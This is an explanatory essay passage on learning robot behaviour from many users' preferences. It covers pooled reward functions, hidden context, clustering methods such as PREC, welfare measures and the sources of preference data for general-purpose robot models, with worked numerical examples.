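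Even a gentle method such as distraction can restrict a person's autonomy, as Kubota and colleagues acknowledge. They note that a personalised robot may be especially good at distracting someone from what she wants because it has learned what else she likes. A person who forgets the conversation can't complain about it afterwards, so her family should know when the robot uses distraction, and one named person who knows her should be able to forbid it.

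How much justification a robot needs to override a person's wishes depends on the method and the danger. If a woman with dementia refuses a walk, the robot needs very little justification to suggest one the next morning, because she can refuse again. It needs much more to keep reminding her until she gives in, and pulling her out of her armchair to exercise would be indefensible. If she has climbed on an unsteady chair to reach a cupboard, the robot can reasonably steady it without her permission, because she could break her hip before anyone finds out what she wanted.

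## One robot policy for many users

The family of the woman with dementia could watch how she responded to one robot and adjust it. A manufacturer with thousands of customers can't study each of them that closely, so it may ship one policy to everyone or offer a few to choose from.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to keep the number of policies small. Each customer provides little data, and some of their answers are mistakes, so a reward function learned from one customer alone can be badly wrong. The third reason is that somebody has to check every policy before people use it. In the United States, the rules for medical exoskeletons that power the legs include software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A company that learned a separate policy for each of 10,000 wearers might have to check 10,000 policies.

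### Ten users and one reward function

Suppose ten people compare a fast handover with a slow one. Seven of them always choose fast and three always choose slow. The manufacturer pools their answers and fits a single reward function, so the software sees that people chose fast 70% of the time. With β = 1, the choice formula gives 70% when the reward difference is:

R(fast) − R(slow) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

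This describes someone who mildly prefers speed and would pick the slow handover three times in ten. None of the ten users has this preference. Planning software also picks the trajectory with the highest reward, however small its lead, so the robot gives all ten people the fast handover.

Recording who gave each answer would help much more than collecting more answers, which would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. If all ten people mildly preferred speed, each would have a 17% chance of giving the same answer five times in a row, and the chance that all ten did so would be about 1 in 50 million. Five answers from each person are therefore enough to show that the group is divided, as long as the software records who gave each one.

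Pooling also gives more weight to people who answer more questions. If the three who like slow handovers get tired and stop after ten answers each, while the other seven give 50 each, 92% of the answers will favour fast handovers. The learned difference then rises to 2.46 without any change in people's preferences.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the software does not receive. Here the hidden context is the identity of the person answering. For the feeding robot, it was whether guests were present, which the robot didn't record.

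They prove that a pooled model in this situation ranks the options by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of answers it wins against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited answers, equal numbers of questions about every pair of options, and a model that can give each option any score.

With two options, the Borda count just follows the majority. With more, the result can depend on which other options the engineers include. Suppose they add two even slower handovers, and all ten people agree that "slow" is better than "slower" and "slower" is better than "slowest". The middle column below shows the Borda counts if everyone answers honestly:

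| Handover | Honest answers | Seven people pretend to like "slow" least |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70% | 70% |
| Slow | 77% | 30% |
| Slower | 43% | 67% |
| Slowest | 10% | 33% |

Seven of the ten people still prefer the fast handover, but the slow one now comes first because it gains from wins over two options that nobody wanted. The seven can return the fast handover to first place by pretending that they like the slow one least, as the last column shows. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how the pooling works may have a reason to misreport their preferences like this.

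Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The change slightly helps most users but badly hurts those who need the grant to afford college.

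The same can happen with the handover. Suppose a fast handover is worth 1 point more than a slow one to each of the seven people, but 5 points less to each of the other three, because it frightens them. On average, fast is worth 0.8 points less than slow, yet the ten people give the same answers as before, so the software still learns that fast is better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average reward from such comparisons alone. Pooling ranks options by their average reward in some cases, for example when people's differences resemble random noise that is equally large for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues also don't think strong preferences should always count for more, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

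One proposed method gives each option a range of scores instead of a single score, and the range stays wide when people disagree, however many answers they give. It was tested on language-model data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring replies by the low end of the range reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions. For a robot, engineers could learn from a wide range that people disagree about the fast handover, but not which customers dislike it.

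### Sorting users into groups

Kim and colleagues' method, PREC, does use the identity of the person answering. Users label short clips of a robot as good or bad, and different users can label different clips. The method then has three stages.

1. The software pools everyone's clips without the labels and trains a neural network, called the encoder, to predict how the robot's position and movement will change from one moment to the next. The encoder learns a compact description of the robot's behaviour, which mistaken labels can't distort because it never receives any.
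2. The engineers choose the number of groups. Each group has its own reward function, which uses the encoder's description. The software puts every user in the group whose reward function best explains her labels, then retrains each reward function on its members' labels. It repeats this eight times, so people can move between groups as the reward functions improve.
3. The software trains one policy for each group from recordings, so nobody has to try out a half-trained robot.

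Suppose one group's reward function gives a member a 90% chance of calling a fast clip good and a 10% chance of calling a slow clip good. Another group's reward function reverses these chances. A new user calls one fast clip good, one slow clip bad and, by mistake, another fast clip bad. The probability of her answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under the first reward function and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under the second, so she joins the group that likes speed despite her mistake.

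Small groups can still be a problem, because a reward function trained on three people's labels may fit their mistakes. PREC therefore includes outsiders' labels in each group, at 5% of the weight of a member's. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the assumed group sizes stay fixed, repeating the sorting and retraining never makes their measure of fit worse, though the software may not find the best grouping.

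### Three measures of welfare

Kim and colleagues compare policies for a whole population by scoring how well each user's policy suits her, from 0 to 1, and combining the scores in three ways. Utilitarian welfare is the average over all users. Egalitarian welfare is the average over the 30% of users with the lowest scores. Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which for ten users is the tenth root of the product of their scores. One very low score lowers the geometric mean much more than it lowers the ordinary average.

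The choice of measure can decide which policy a company ships. Here are some possible scores for the ten users:

| Policy for everyone | Each of the seven | Each of the three | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Slow | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Utilitarian welfare favours the fast policy because small gains for seven people outweigh large losses for the three who hate it. Egalitarian welfare favours the slow policy, which is hard to justify because it raises the lowest score only from 0.40 to 0.45 compared with the medium policy, while cutting the satisfaction of seven people by more than a third. Nash welfare favours the medium policy, which gives nobody what they want but avoids terrible results for anyone. If the company can ship both the fast and the slow policy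 and give each person the one they prefer, everyone scores 0.90 and the measures agree.

All three measures assume that a satisfaction score of 0.4 means the same for every user. Kim and colleagues could assume this because they wrote the formula for every user's satisfaction. Real people have no common scale, so a company would have to decide how to compare one person's mild annoyance with another's fright.

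### Thirty scripted users

The 30 users in Kim and colleagues' experiments were simulated. Each was a short program that scored clips on three features and labelled a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5. The robots were also simulated, and they did no tasks for people. They were four standard test bodies that learn to run or hop: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a flat "half cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Users of the hopper and the walker scored clips on energy use, steady posture and a regular gait, while users of the other two scored them on steady posture, keeping direction and reaching a target speed.

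Kim and colleagues tested the grouping alone, using 50 labels from each user. They measured how well the groups matched the users' true preferences with the silhouette score, which is higher when people are close to their own group and far from the others. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternatives 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27, even though that alternative had access to the three features the users cared about and PREC did not. The alternative estimated each person's preferences separately before grouping people, so errors from having few labels carried over into the groups.

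For the welfare test, users gave 50 labels each for the hopper and the walker and 100 for the other two robots. Kim and colleagues compared PREC with five alternatives. Two trained a single policy on everybody's labels, one with extra steps to cope with disagreement. A third trained a separate reward function and policy for each user from only that user's labels. The other two used a shared model that also learned a set of numbers describing each user. When the labels contained no mistakes, PREC with three or five groups had the highest welfare on all three measures for all four robots. The results were mostly similar when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human error.

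These are PREC's average scores across versions with two, three and five groups:

| Simulated robot | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 | 0.785 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.427 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.753 |
| Walker | 0.577 | 0.481 | 0.572 |

A policy can rank well and still serve some users poorly. On the ant, the nine worst-off users scored 0.165 on average, about a third of the average for all users.

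The encoder seems to contribute more than the sharing of labels between groups. Removing the encoder lowered utilitarian welfare for the hopper from 0.766 to 0.643, while removing the sharing lowered it only to 0.747. Removing both gave 0.680, which is better than removing the encoder alone, although Kim and colleagues write that the version without either was the weakest. Their results for the ant without either component must also contain an error, because they give a geometric mean of 0.421 and an ordinary mean of 0.413, and a geometric mean can't be higher than the ordinary mean.

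PREC's advantage depends on labels being scarce. In a test on the hopper, it did well with 10 to 50 labels per user, although a single pooled policy served the worst-off users about as well as any alternative when there were few labels. With 500 labels per user, a separate policy for each user gave the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare. Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work needed three to five seconds per answer, so 500 answers would take about half an hour. But changing the Footropter's settings took about a minute, so 500 trials of a prosthetic foot would take its wearer more than eight hours.

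Scripted users may also suit the method better than real people would, because they never change their minds and their preferences depend only on the same three features. Kim and colleagues plan to test PREC with real people and physical robots.

### Groups with readable values

PREC's groups come without an explanation, so a regulator could see that 12 people share a policy but not what they have in common. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, make this visible by assuming that people agree on what a value means but disagree about how much it matters. For a car, the reward function of a group looks like this:

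R = w₁ × achievement + w₂ × safety + w₃ × comfort

Achievement here means reaching the destination. The software learns one shared formula for each value, and a separate set of weights and a policy for each group. It learns these from everyone's answers about which of two trajectories is safer, which is more comfortable and so on, and which they prefer overall. It also chooses the number of groups, up to a limit, by balancing how well the groups fit their members against how different the groups are from each other.

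Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated societies. In the first, set in a burning building, 15 agents had five ways of weighing professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The software found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. The groups' weights predicted 97% of the agents' overall preferences, compared with 92% for an earlier method adapted to the task. In the second society, 28 agents had 14 ways of weighing the car's three values. The software found four to six groups and predicted 91% of preferences, compared with 89% for the earlier method.

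The explanation requires more answers. Each agent in the car test had supplied 100 overall comparisons and 100 for each of the three values before the software asked any further questions. The main assumption, that people agree on what each value means, may also fail for robots in the home. One user may think a robot arm is safe if it moves slowly, while another may think it is safe if it stays far away. A single formula for safety would then misrepresent at least one of them, whatever weight the software gives to safety. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite medicine as a field where people largely agree on what values mean, and suggest that future versions could allow for different meanings. In some runs, two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy, so recognising that people differ did not always change how the robot behaved.

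### One policy with adjustable settings

A company could instead ship a single policy that behaves differently on request. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained such a policy by having annotators compare pairs of trajectories on qualities they could name themselves, such as speed or carefulness. It learned how behaviour varies with each quality, so a user can ask for more of one or less of another without retraining the policy.

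On four tasks with a real robot arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, this method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. In a simulated task, the same policy could put a nut on either of two pegs, depending on the request. Ten people who disagree about speed could therefore share one policy and each set the speed themselves, rather than depend on software to guess which group they belong to. The company would still have to check the whole range of settings. The current version also has a fixed list of qualities, so a user who cares about something else has no setting for it.

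Some evidence suggests that a few fixed policies will not be enough. ELSP's *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* describes experiments at the University of Massachusetts Lowell in which people taught a robot arm household tasks, such as loading a dishwasher and closing it. Preferred movements varied between users and between tasks, especially in smoothness. A user may belong in one group for loading the dishwasher and another for closing it, so a company would need to group people separately for each task. Like the passengers in the driving studies, participants also wanted the robot to behave differently from how they did the task themselves.

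Shared and individual data can also serve different purposes. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) trained an assistant on simulated people and then tested it with real ones. The simulated data showed which aspects of the assistant's behaviour people tend to care about, but not what a particular user preferred for each aspect. For the ten users, pooled data could show that handover speed matters, and the robot could then learn each person's preferred speed by asking them one question.

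### When a group becomes a stereotype

Researchers grouped robot users long before PREC. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) describes software that sorted 18 people by how they shared a job of placing and drilling screws. It found two types, which a human expert named "safe" and "efficient". The safe type wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, while the efficient type alternated placing and drilling. The data don't establish that the first group waited for safety, since someone may wait because she likes to finish one job before starting another. A company that gave the "safe" group a slower robot would be acting on the name rather than on anything these people had chosen.

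*Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (2021) likewise sorts people into a small set of "dominant preferences", and cites earlier work on "human preference stereotypes". Sorting people by their own answers is better than sorting them by age or sex, because it starts from what each person has expressed. But it still resembles stereotyping in one way, because the software fills in what a person hasn't said with what similar people said. If most users who want slow handovers also want a silent robot, a blind user who wants slow handovers may get a robot she can't hear coming.

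PREC also has to assign every user to a group. Suppose eight of ten users want speed, one wants a slow arm and one wants an arm that always approaches from the left. With two groups, at least one person shares a policy with people who want something else. Whoever chooses the number of groups therefore influences how small a minority can be and still get its own policy. The software could at least flag a person whose labels no group explains well, and the company could let people try another group's policy and switch, because a poor match is much less of a problem when the person knows about her group and can easily leave it.

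People who never answered are worse off, because none of the welfare measures includes them. If only one of the three people who like slow handovers takes part, seven of the eight participants want speed and the learned difference rises to 1.95. The people who most need slow handovers may be the ones missing, for example because they can't operate the rating screen. Testing on able-bodied people in place of disabled users also leaves them out. Dennler and colleagues learned features from 25 people exploring a robot's signals. The participants were aged 19 to 43, with a median age of 25, so the features may miss what an 80-year-old notices.

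### Who trains general-purpose robot models

Companies and universities are now building large models meant to control many kinds of robot, and other models that judge how well those robots perform. If many manufacturers build on the same model, the preferences in its training data will affect more people than the preferences in a single product would. Research papers from 2026 show several sources for the judgements of robot performance, though companies may tune the robots they sell differently.

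Some "preferences" do not come from people's choices. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. Their software generates comparisons by ranking a success above a failure, a video of the requested task above one of a different task, and a video played forwards above one that partly runs backwards. Robots trained with this model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternatives. But these rules do not rank a fast handover against a slow one, because both are complete successes. The software also samples the same number of frames from every video to stop the model from using length as a sign of quality.

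Other training signals do favour some users over others. Torne and colleagues describe π*0.6, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, as learning from whether a task succeeded and how much time remained until it finished. That signal favours finishing sooner, which suits seven of the ten users.

AI models supply some of the judgements too. *RoboDemo* (2026) used GPT-6 to make over 45,000 judgements about which recorded demonstrations would be useful examples for a robot. *RoboJudge* (2026) used three commercial models to propose scores for videos of robots, and human annotators then corrected them. Annotators may keep a suggested score when they would have chosen a different one themselves, so the models may still influence the final scores.

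When people make the judgements from scratch, often only a few people do so. *WorldPhy* (2026) has more than 12,000 ratings from four annotators with robotics experience, mostly on whether generated videos of robots obey the laws of physics. Four experts may be enough for that, because the answer doesn't depend on what users prefer. For *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators compared videos of robots on smoothness, continuity, task completion and use of force, and the majority's answer was recorded as the human preference. They were unanimous on about 80% of pairs, so on the rest, one of the three did not share the recorded preference.

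*RobotEQ-Video* (2026) covers whether a robot's action would be appropriate in a social situation, a question on which people have more reason to differ. To reduce cultural bias, the researchers had eight Chinese students judge videos of Chinese people. They had already removed candidates whose agreement with the others was below average, and they left out actions on which the remaining annotators disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable for a benchmark, but it can also remove a minority. If the ten handover users were screened this way, each of the seven who like speed would agree with six of the other nine people, and each of the three who don't would agree with only two. The average is 4.8, so the rule would remove all three. The remaining seven would agree on every question, and nothing in the data would show that anyone had wanted a slow handover.
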